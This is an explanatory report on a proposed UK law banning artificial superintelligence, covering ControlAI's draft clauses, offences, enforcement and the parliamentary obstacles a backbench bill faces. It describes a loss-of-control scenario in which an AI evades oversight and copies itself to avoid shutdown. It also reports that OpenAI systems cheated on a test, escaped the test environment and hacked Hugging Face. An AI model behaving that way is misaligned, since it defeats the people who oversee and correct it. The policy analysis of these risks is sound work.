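# The United Kingdom's prospects of legislating a superintelligence ban

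## What a superintelligence ban is and how Britain makes law

A superintelligence ban is a law that makes it an offence to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks. No country has one. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill in the House of Commons that would make the United Kingdom the first. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote the draft. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government has said it is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

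### Superintelligence, frontier AI and extinction risk

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. When a peer asked in January 2026 how ministers planned to regulate it, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that people were still debating how to define it and whether it could be achieved, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Three days later the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko offered the Lords a definition from a Google DeepMind paper (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The paper sorts AI into five levels, from Level 1, which matches an unskilled person, to Level 5, which outperforms every human. A Level 5 system counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI) only if it does so across a wide range of tasks.

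Campaigners and legislators use other definitions. ControlAI describes superintelligence as "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined", a much higher threshold than DeepMind's level 5. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower one, covering any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that wording might cover models not much more capable than those companies already sell. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by whether a system could neutralise or get around human authorities, rather than by how intelligent it is, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

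Frontier AI is easier to define because it already exists. The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in 2026 come mainly from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

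Many researchers expect frontier AI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Each generation designs a better successor, and people lose the chance to inspect the steps. On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned that AI was advancing towards this and called it "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

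Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills everyone. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that people could lose control of an AI system. In this scenario, developers train a system whose aims they can neither fully specify nor check. The system becomes capable enough to work out that people might switch it off or correct it, which would interfere with those aims. It therefore evades oversight, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere, and people can't regain control. The worst outcome is extinction, but humans could also survive and permanently lose power over events. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, calls such pathways theoretical and their likelihood uncertain.

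AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of a species-ending risk from AI within ten years. That is one expert's judgement, and no experiment could yield such a number. There is firmer evidence that existing models can escape containment on a small scale. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel recounts how OpenAI's systems, looking for ways to cheat on a test in 2026, escaped the test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show whether a far more capable system would go on to threaten humanity.

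### A ban, binding regulation and voluntary commitments

Politicians who call for action on superintelligence may be asking for any of three different things, and they often ask for two of them together.

A superintelligence ban makes it an offence to build any system that meets the legal definition, no matter how carefully a company works or how many tests it runs. A peer asked for roughly this on 8 January 2026, in a debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, urging the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international prohibition.

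Binding regulation lets companies build AI if they meet legal duties, and penalises them if they don't. The duties might be to test models before release, report accidents or let inspectors in. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't forbid superintelligence. Labour's 2024 election manifesto also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Sobel quoted this promise in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) and complained that more than a year had passed without a bill.

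Voluntary commitments are promises that a company can withdraw without breaking the law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 AI companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. British testing of frontier models is also voluntary. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The story was politically awkward for ministers, who had no statutory power to demand the model. After the Hugging Face hack, a Commons committee asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments are still enough or whether it plans statutory requirements.

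Britain relies on voluntary measures for now. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that some sector-specific laws and general emergency powers might apply to AI, but that English law had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

The line between a ban and regulation can blur. Suppose Parliament required every developer to prove, before training a system, that it would stay under human control. The requirement would work as a ban until someone could supply the proof. Sobel argued in LabourList for regulation that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence, which is also the purpose of a ban. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that the Plaid Cymru MP likewise planned to call for both binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions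 on developing superintelligence in a Commons debate on 26 October 2026.

In his PoliticsHome article, Sobel cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The 70-odd signatories of the September letter asked Burnham to back the ban. An MP can support binding regulation but reject the ban, so the members of the coalition can't all be assumed to support the ban.

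### How a bill becomes an Act

Only Parliament can create a ban of this kind. Its two chambers are the House of Commons, which has 650 elected MPs, and the House of Lords, most of whose members are appointed for life. A bill, or draft law, may start in either House, and both must normally agree on the same text.

A bill goes through much the same stages in each House. First reading is a formality, with no debate. At second reading members debate the principle and can reject the whole bill. A committee then goes through it clause by clause and votes on amendments. At report stage the full House can amend it again, and third reading is the last vote on the finished text. The bill then moves to the other House, and if members there change anything, it goes back and forth until the two Houses agree. The UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) page sets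 out this route for one backbench bill of the present session. The bill becomes an Act when it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, which no monarch has refused since 1708.

The Lords usually give way. Under the Parliament Acts, they can delay most bills that begin in the Commons by about a year but can't block them permanently. They also follow a convention, dating from the 1940s, of not voting down government bills that carry out a manifesto promise. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding AI regulation but didn't mention a ban, so peers would have more freedom to resist a ban than to resist the regulation.

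Time is the harder obstacle, because Parliament works in sessions, usually of about a year, and a bill that hasn't received Royal Assent by the end of the session normally dies, though ministers can ask the House to carry over a government bill. A peer's bill to regulate AI had its first reading on 4 March 2025, in the 2024–26 session, and the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) page lists no later stage.

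Ministers control most of the House of Commons' time. Its rules give government business priority at every sitting, apart from a limited number of days for opposition parties and backbenchers. At the start of each session, the King's Speech, which ministers write, lists the bills they plan to bring forward, and their majority lets them set a timetable for each one. A bill from anyone outside the government is a private member's bill, and it competes with others like it for time on a handful of Fridays. Ministers can block such a bill without voting it down, by not giving it the time it needs to finish. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says that bills without government backing usually have little chance of becoming law and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Campaigners for a backbench bill therefore soon need to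 persuade the prime minister to support it.

### The government of 2026

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 with a majority of more than 170. By March 2026 it held 404 of the 650 seats, with 326 needed for a majority, according to Wikipedia's *Next United Kingdom general election*. A government with that margin can pass a contested bill despite a sizeable revolt by its own MPs, and it can ignore a bill with 70 supporters spread across both Houses and several parties.

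Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the middle of the parliament. Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, won a by-election to enter the Commons, and Starmer resigned as Labour leader three days later. The Irish Times' *After decade of chaos, UK's ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026) reports that no challenger came forward and that a huge majority of Labour's MPs nominated Burnham. Starmer tendered his resignation as prime minister to the King on 20 July 2026, and Burnham took office the same day (Frayer, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*). There was no general election, so the 2024 manifesto is still the one on which Labour's MPs won their seats. The 2026–27 session opened under Starmer, so its King's Speech set out his plans rather than Burnham's.

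Burnham scrapped the technology department and the post of technology secretary and moved the work into a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* describes. But he promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that Narayan works jointly in the new department and the Cabinet Office, with the right to attend Cabinet, where senior ministers settle policy. His official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists AISI under his Cabinet Office role. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Very few people would now be involved in any decision to give a ban government time in Parliament.

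The next general election must take place by 15 August 2029. A prime minister can call one sooner, but Parliament dissolves automatically five years after it first met, and voting follows 25 working days later, according to the Institute for Government's *Calling a general election*. From December 2026, that leaves Labour at most a little over two and a half years.

### What being first would mean

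Breese reported in October 2026 that no country had laws specific to superintelligence, though politicians had proposed them in the UK, the EU and the United States. The American proposal is the closest parallel. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, five days before Sobel introduced his bill, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

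Pinsent Masons thought in September that the American bill was unlikely to get far against the Trump administration and a Republican Congress. But Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Britain may therefore lose any lead it has.

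At Labour's conference in September, Narayan said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Buyers told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners but is probably not committing a crime. A lack of data centres is not a legal ban either, and ministers are trying to end the shortage.

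Britain would therefore be first if an Act making it an offence to build superintelligence received Royal Assent before any other country passed such a law. The offence would apply only once the relevant sections came into force, which can take a while. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, has never taken effect. A later Parliament could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote. A ban on building superintelligence in Britain would leave laboratories in California or China free to continue, which is why Sobel's bill would also oblige the government to seek an international agreement.

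Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so the only safe time to forbid one is before it exists. They think Britain is well placed to go first and bring others along because it hosted the first AI safety summit, built AISI and takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Sceptics reply that nobody can yet define with confidence what the law would forbid, and that little of the most advanced AI development takes place in Britain. They think narrower measures against particular security risks would do more good. The government has said it is exploring such measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

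## The Artificial Superintelligence Bill: what it would prohibit

### Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft

The purpose of the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, as Stan quotes it, is to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking leave to introduce a bill. An MP needs only a title and a brief statement of purpose at that stage, and the full text often appears only shortly before second reading. UK Parliament (2026) listed his motion for 8 September.

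ControlAI's text has a slightly different title, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but Pinsent Masons treats the two as the same bill. According to MLex, ControlAI published the text on 7 September and announced that Sobel would propose it the next day. Sobel had outlined a similar law for LabourList nine months earlier, with a ban on pursuing superintelligence and a monitoring regime to support it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with supporting the drafting.

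It is unclear whether Parliament has printed its own text. A delay would be normal, as the UK Parliament page for another bill, introduced on 8 July 2026, still had only the record of the Commons debate some weeks later. ControlAI's wording may have changed slightly, since Pinsent Masons' quotation differs by one word from a version the group had online before September. Sobel could make larger changes before the bill is printed. For now, ControlAI's draft is the only detailed account of what the ban would involve.

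The draft has 42 clauses and gives nearly all its powers to "the Secretary of State", which it defines as the home secretary. Acts usually don't specify which secretary of state they mean, so that a prime minister can move responsibilities between departments. ControlAI's definition would make the minister for policing and domestic security responsible for the ban, rather than the ministers who now run AI policy.

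### A definition based on power over the authorities

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A spam filter would meet that definition, so clause 3 alone must limit which systems count as superintelligence.

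A model that was better at mathematics than every living mathematician would therefore be legal if it posed no threat to the authorities, while a much simpler program might qualify as superintelligence if it could adapt and could shut down military communications. An advantage of this definition is that it relies on the functions of the police and the army, which courts understand, rather than on general intelligence, which they have no way to measure. It also fits the case Sobel made in the Commons, where he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

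Clause 3 doesn't require a system to act on its own initiative, so an adaptive cyberweapon under the full control of a hostile state could count as superintelligence, even though Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be an entity in its own right and not a tool. An earlier amendment of Sobel's was narrower. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system had to be capable of all three, and of the first autonomously.

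Clause 3 is much harder to apply to a system that doesn't exist yet, but a ban would only be useful before the system exists. Directly testing whether a model could neutralise the army would be unsafe, so a prosecutor would have to argue from plans, partial results and expert opinion. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an article for ControlAI, point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have openly said they are building superintelligence, but these statements would help a prosecutor less than one might expect. The companies mean a very intelligent system, and they would tell a court that they intend it to obey the authorities. That defence might fail because clause 3 depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intend, but a jury would still have to decide what an unfinished system would be able to do.

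ControlAI's solution is to apply the law earlier, to things people can already observe. The draft calls these precursors and would monitor some, restrict others and ban the rest.

### Compute, dangerous skills and automated research

A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential to a process that contributes to building superintelligence. Ministers would have to list compute as one, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly to speed up AI work, and could add other resources later. Compute would stay legal in any quantity. The home secretary could designate larger suppliers, such as cloud companies, which would then have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the Act, much as banks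 must report suspected money laundering.

A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- **Cyber attack:** breaking into computer systems without authorisation.
- **Human manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm.
- **Acquiring money:** obtaining or controlling enough assets, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff.
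- **High-risk technology:** designing, making, modifying or procuring dangerous technology, including biological weapons but also vehicles and robots that could injure someone.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill independently. It still acts independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if a person merely supplies money or access at the system's direction.

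Clause 13 would require ministers to prescribe precautions to stop these skills from improving materially. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training and manage other abilities that might carry over into them. That last requirement might force developers to limit programming ability, one of the things their customers most want, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security holes too. The draft puts some limits on ministers. Before making the rules, the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats each precaution addresses and why the package goes no further than necessary, and would then have to review that assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk.

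A precursor accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if someone achieved it. Ministers would have to list automated AI research and development as one, which is the route to recursive self-improvement. The draft describes it as enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims or methods of the work and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage.

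### The offences

The draft's main offences differ in the state of mind that a prosecutor would have to prove, as well as in the penalty.

| Clause | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention or reckless disregard | Life imprisonment; for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
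| 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | Same as clause 7 |
| 14 | Pursuing a precursor accelerant | Intention | Same as clause 7 |
| 13 | Failing to take prescribed precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine at a level that ministers would set |
| 19 | Giving false information or destroying records | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
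| 25–30 | Obstructing an inspector, or disobeying a notice or direction | Intention for obstruction; otherwise none, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

Clause 7 uses "facilitating" broadly, to include any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. A security company might, with its clients' consent, train a model to break into their networks so that it can find weaknesses before criminals do. The model could also break in without consent, so the company would be deliberately improving a precursor skill. Clause 7 rules out the defences that the work had a good purpose, followed a voluntary safety code or was a sideline to other research. On a plain reading, the company's engineers could face life imprisonment.

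The deployment offence is narrower, because recklessness isn't enough. English courts usually presume that defendants must know the facts that make their conduct criminal. If they applied that presumption here, a British firm that carelessly ran a superintelligent model developed abroad would probably not be guilty under clause 9. The development offence wouldn't cover the firm either, because it did not develop the model. This gap is odd because the UK imports most of its frontier AI.

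### How clause 8 presumes a risk

The draft would cover developers who never set out to build superintelligence if they were reckless. Clause 8 sets two conditions for recklessness. First, there must have been a substantial risk that the developer's activities could create superintelligence or facilitate its creation. Second, the developer must have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have done so.

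Under clause 8(2), the court must presume a substantial risk if the developer's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or were materially connected with one. Without this presumption, proving the risk would probably be the hard part, given how much experts disagree about it.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model to write better software, and tests show that the finished model can, without human help, break into networks that the previous version could not. The court would presume a substantial risk. If the company also skipped one of the precautions prescribed under clause 13, and the lapse was materially connected with the risk, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Even if the company took every precaution, the court would still have to consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the company ignored warnings or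 test results, and what else it did to reduce the danger before deciding whether it was reckless.

Under Clause 8, a company can cite extra measures to prevent superintelligence as evidence that it was careful, but not measures to contain or supervise a superintelligent system once it exists, however much it spent on them. This distinction follows from Sobel's premise, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep such a system under control. A laboratory that rejected the premise would find the rule unfair.

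The presumption would probably apply to most new frontier models. Leahy and Alfour themselves describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and general improvements to models tend to raise this skill along with the others. Existing companies would therefore worry more about Clause 8 than about the definition of superintelligence.

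It's uncertain whether a company could rebut the presumption. The provision on skipped precautions expressly allows for contrary evidence, but clause 8(2) doesn't mention any. Courts would probably still allow it, because a presumption that nobody could challenge would be hard to reconcile with the right to a fair trial.

### Penalties for companies and staff

The maximum corporate fine follows the formula in the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's law on harmful online content. For a continuing offence, a court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware and order their destruction, except for anything needed as evidence.

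The American bill is more lenient on people, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but harsher on companies, which face what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office calls a "corporate death penalty". A rich company might risk a 10% fine if it expected superintelligence to be valuable enough. Losing its models would be harder to accept, and its directors would also risk prison.

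Clause 22 extends liability beyond directors. Anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. To defend themselves, individuals would have to show that they had no intention of taking part in such activities, that they could not reasonably have known, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had read about the risks in the newspapers might struggle to show the second. Judges would have to consider seniority and cooperation in sentencing, so the engineer would be unlikely to receive anything close to a life sentence, but the threat alone could make it difficult to recruit AI researchers in Britain.

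The bill would require ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that a developer who accidentally produced a dangerous result wouldn't hide it for fear of prosecution. Whistle-blowers could report anonymously to the police or another enforcement body, and would have immunity if they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

### Inspections, suspensions and emergency directions

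Inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable time, and the draft doesn't require a warrant. They could examine equipment and data, demand explanations and make a company give them access to any AI system for testing. They could also forbid the company from watching the test or keeping the results. The draft gives no reason for this secrecy, but the obvious one is that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

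The home secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop an activity, or the use of particular equipment, if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the Act or was likely to, and if the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The home secretary could give an emergency direction even to a company that had broken no rule, if a precursor skill in one of its systems had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security and the direction was necessary to deal with the risk.

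The bill limits emergency directions more tightly than suspension notices. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and the home secretary can renew it only after a review and a statement to Parliament. A suspension notice has no maximum length and needs no statement. Neither comes with a right of appeal or compensation, so a company that thought the home secretary had made a mistake would have to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the decision was lawful but does not remake it. Ministers could partly offset these weaknesses in practice by handing enforcement to a public body with technical expertise, which clause 31 allows.

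### The duty to seek a treaty

Part 5 would oblige the home secretary to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence worldwide and controls its precursors. The agreement should include inspections to check that members comply and measures to induce other countries to join. The Foreign Office would normally negotiate treaties, so giving this duty to the home secretary may be an unintended effect of how the bill defines "Secretary of State".

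The home secretary would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament. The first report would have to set out Britain's negotiating aims. The draft requires talks with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but it lets the home secretary decide which other governments to approach and doesn't name China. A court could examine whether the home secretary had genuinely sought a treaty, but it could not require that one be agreed.

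The bill would also require the home secretary, within six months of Royal Assent, to prepare plans for the possibility that someone in Britain or abroad is building superintelligence or has already built it. The plans would cover the armed forces, the intelligence services, the police and the continuity of government, and officials would have to rehearse them every six months.

The Act, including its domestic ban, would come into force three months after Royal Assent, whatever other countries had done.

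### What would apply after three months

On that date, the ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence would apply, because the Act itself defines superintelligence. The precursor provisions would not yet apply, because each depends on regulations, which are detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Nobody could commit the clause 14 offence until the home secretary specified automated AI research as an accelerant, and the presumption of risk in clause 8 could not apply until there was a list of precursor skills.

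The draft tells the home secretary to make these regulations but sets no deadline. A minister who disliked the policy could leave the most practical parts of the ban unimplemented for a long time, though a court might eventually object. Ministers would also have to set the precautions, the fines for ignoring them and the details of what compute suppliers must report. The self-reporting and whistle-blowing schemes do have a deadline, of six months. The main offences would take effect after three months, so a researcher who found something alarming in between might have no protection for reporting it.

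Parliament would have little say over the most important regulations. By default the draft uses the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House votes against them. The affirmative procedure, which requires both Houses to approve, applies if ministers add a fifth skill to the list, but not to the regulations that bring the first four into effect or those that bring the accelerant offence and its life sentence into force. Oddly, the home secretary would need an affirmative vote to remove a single cloud company from the register of compute suppliers.

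### Automated research in 2026

If ministers did specify automated AI research, the offence might apply to work that companies already do. On 30 November Burnham read MPs a letter from AISI, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development, but it was unsure how far the process would go. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who had asked Burnham about it, said some companies were beginning to improve AI with no humans in the loop.

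The bill would not prohibit ordinary use of a coding assistant, because an engineer who decides what to build and asks a model to write the code has specified the aims and methods in advance. But if the engineer leaves a group of AI agents running overnight to choose their own experiments, train small models and act on the results, the agents have material autonomy because nobody has approved each stage beforehand. If they are also doing a substantial part of the research, the company falls within clause 14.

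But a company could easily avoid the offence by having a manager approve each stage as it came up, whether or not the manager understood the proposal. As drafted, the offence might therefore change companies' paperwork more than their research. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is nominal or perfunctory, but it has no such wording for accelerants. It also doesn't define a "material stage", which could be one training run or a year's research programme.

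It is also unclear how clauses 6 and 14 fit together. Clause 6 defines an accelerant as an objective, but clause 14 bans "activities falling within the description" of one. A company might have humans approve every step today while working towards a fully automated researcher. That company is already guilty if the crime is pursuing the objective, but not if the crime is letting AI systems do the research. ControlAI presumably wants to stop the company before it succeeds, but a criminal court would tend to resolve real doubt in the defendant's favour.

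### Faulty cross-references

The draft also contains clear cross-referencing errors. Clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence under clause 13(7), which is about reviewing the precautionary assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9). Clause 18 attaches the penalties for pursuing an accelerant to clause 14(1), which doesn't exist, because clause 14 has no subsections. The inspection powers in clause 25 repeat that error. They also cite clause 12(9), which lets ministers make regulations, apparently instead of clause 12(10), which contains the duty to report suspicions. Two subsections of clause 6 refer to themselves. Clause 34 cites clause 36 for the definition of "reporting period", which is in clause 35(8).

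These cross-reference errors look like remnants of earlier drafts with different numbering, and they would be easy to fix. If enacted, they would matter because a life sentence depends on a reference to a provision that doesn't exist. Courts can correct an obvious slip in a statute, but they are more cautious when the correction would expose someone to punishment.

The lack of a general definition of a "material" improvement is more serious. Clause 13 defines the word, for that clause only, as an increase that an expert in evaluating AI would consider meaningful on the available evidence. Clauses 7 and 8 use the same word in the tests for whether someone has facilitated superintelligence and whether a court should presume a substantial risk. A judge might apply clause 13's definition there too, though the clause's wording suggests it shouldn't be used elsewhere.

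### Objections and ControlAI's replies

The government has not published a clause-by-clause critique of the draft. Ministers could adopt parts of it without the ban, as the narrower security measures that Figueiredo reported they are exploring. The clauses on inspections, customer records for compute and emergency directions would give ministers powers over frontier AI that they currently lack, and none of them depends on a correct definition of superintelligence.

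A broader objection is that the draft uses precursors as proxies for the real danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how rules for new technologies often depend on proxies, and how a rule can become useless or harmful when its proxy stops tracking its purpose. The draft could cover too much or too little. Its wording on high-risk technology could include a logistics program that independently buys delivery vans, since vans are vehicles that can injure people, unless a court required a more unusual risk. It could also miss a system that becomes dangerous through an ability nobody thought to list. ControlAI has partly allowed for this by letting ministers add skills, resources and accelerants as the technology changes, but the draft does not let them remove any of the four skills it names.

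In remarks published by California Insider in December 2025, before the draft came out, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that a ban with restrictions on precursors would leave many harmless, specialised uses of AI alone. He is right about systems that read medical scans or predict the weather, which need none of the four skills. His argument is less convincing for general-purpose models, which acquire new skills as a side effect of general improvement, and for the defensive security work that clause 7 would apparently criminalise.

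Another complaint is that Britain would give up a valuable technology while its rivals carried on. Leahy and Alfour answer that superintelligence would be no advantage to the country that built it, since a system nobody can control threatens that country's government first. They therefore support national bans on superintelligence even without a treaty. They describe precursors, however, as useful to armies, scientists and businesses. Writing about the United States, they warn that "unilaterally banning any of them would be a hit to America", and they recommend instead international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

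The draft is consistent with that advice on compute, which Britain would only monitor, but departs from it on automated research, which Britain would ban alone, and on deliberate improvements to the four skills. ControlAI could argue that automated research is too close to superintelligence for a ban to wait for a treaty, or that Britain has less to lose than America. To follow Leahy and Alfour's reasoning instead, it could delay clause 14 until other countries adopt the same rule.

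## How far a backbench bill can get

The House of Commons let Sobel introduce his bill on 8 September, but it has not endorsed the ban. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP makes a short speech at a busy time of day and, if the motion succeeds, the bill joins a long queue for debate. Nearly all of these bills fail, usually without being debated.

### Three ways to introduce a bill in the Commons

A backbencher's best route is the ballot, a draw held at the start of each session whose 20 winners can each introduce a bill. Entrants needn't choose a subject beforehand, according to *Private Members' Bills* (2019), a guide from the Hansard Society, a parliamentary research charity. Ballot bills have priority on the first seven of the 13 Fridays that the Commons sets aside for private members' bills each session. The MPs in the top seven places choose their dates first, so each can put a bill at the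 top of one Friday's agenda, the only position certain to get a debate.

An MP who was not drawn in the ballot can use the Ten Minute Rule. Party whips allocate the slots, one each Tuesday and Wednesday. An opponent may speak for ten minutes in reply and can force a vote. If the House allows the bill to be introduced, its sponsor names a Friday for second reading. MPs can't give notice of these motions until the ballot winners have had their day to introduce bills, so ballot bills have usually taken the best places on the Fridays.

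Any MP can also present a bill after giving notice, with no speech and no vote. It then joins the same queue.

The totals below cover sessions from 2010 to 2024 and include bills that started in the Lords. They are sums of House of Commons Library figures on the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* page.

| Route | Bills introduced | Became law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot | 220 | 83 | 38% |
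| Ten Minute Rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Starting in the Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |

Sobel's route, the Ten Minute Rule, has the worst record. MPs introduced 254 such bills in the four sessions from 2019–21 to 2023–24, and none became law.

A ballot place would help a ban less than the table suggests, because many ballot winners choose bills that ministers already like. Some take a "handout bill", which a government department has written for a backbencher to introduce. Successful bills also tend to be narrow. By January 2026, four private members' bills from the Commons had become law in the 2024–26 session, according to an official answer on Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026) page. They dealt with importing pets, dogs that attack livestock, indemnities for the space industry, and postal and proxy voting in Scotland and Wales.

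Backbenchers have occasionally legislated against a government's wishes. In 2019 Yvette Cooper and Hilary Benn each presented a bill to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without a deal, and both became law. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, MPs first voted to take over days normally reserved for government business. They could do so because the government had no reliable majority. Burnham has a large one, so Sobel would need a huge Labour rebellion to do the same.

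### Talking out, objections and money

A Friday sitting runs from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and private members' bills have no timetable. One or two opponents can keep talking until time runs out, which usually ends the bill's chances of becoming law. Its supporters can ask for a closure, a vote to end the debate immediately, but at least 100 MPs must vote for it, which is difficult because most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. The Speaker can also refuse a closure if the House has not debated the bill for long enough.

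Sobel might struggle to find the 100 MPs needed, because ControlAI's coalition includes peers, who can't vote in the Commons, and perhaps MPs who want regulation but not a ban.

At 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills that the House didn't reach. Each can pass second reading without debate unless a single MP calls out "Object". The results can look arbitrary. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 16th May 2025* (2025) page lists bills on secure academies and remote court hearings that went through, and others on dog attacks and bailiffs that were stopped by objections. The sponsor of a blocked bill can name another Friday and try again, often with the same result. A bill with the same title as the one on bailiffs was back on the agenda in November 2026.

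Government whips once objected to almost every undebated bill. The Institute for Government says they now object less often and that more bills get through without debate. But whips would be very unlikely to let through a bill that ministers have publicly rejected and that could send people to prison for life.

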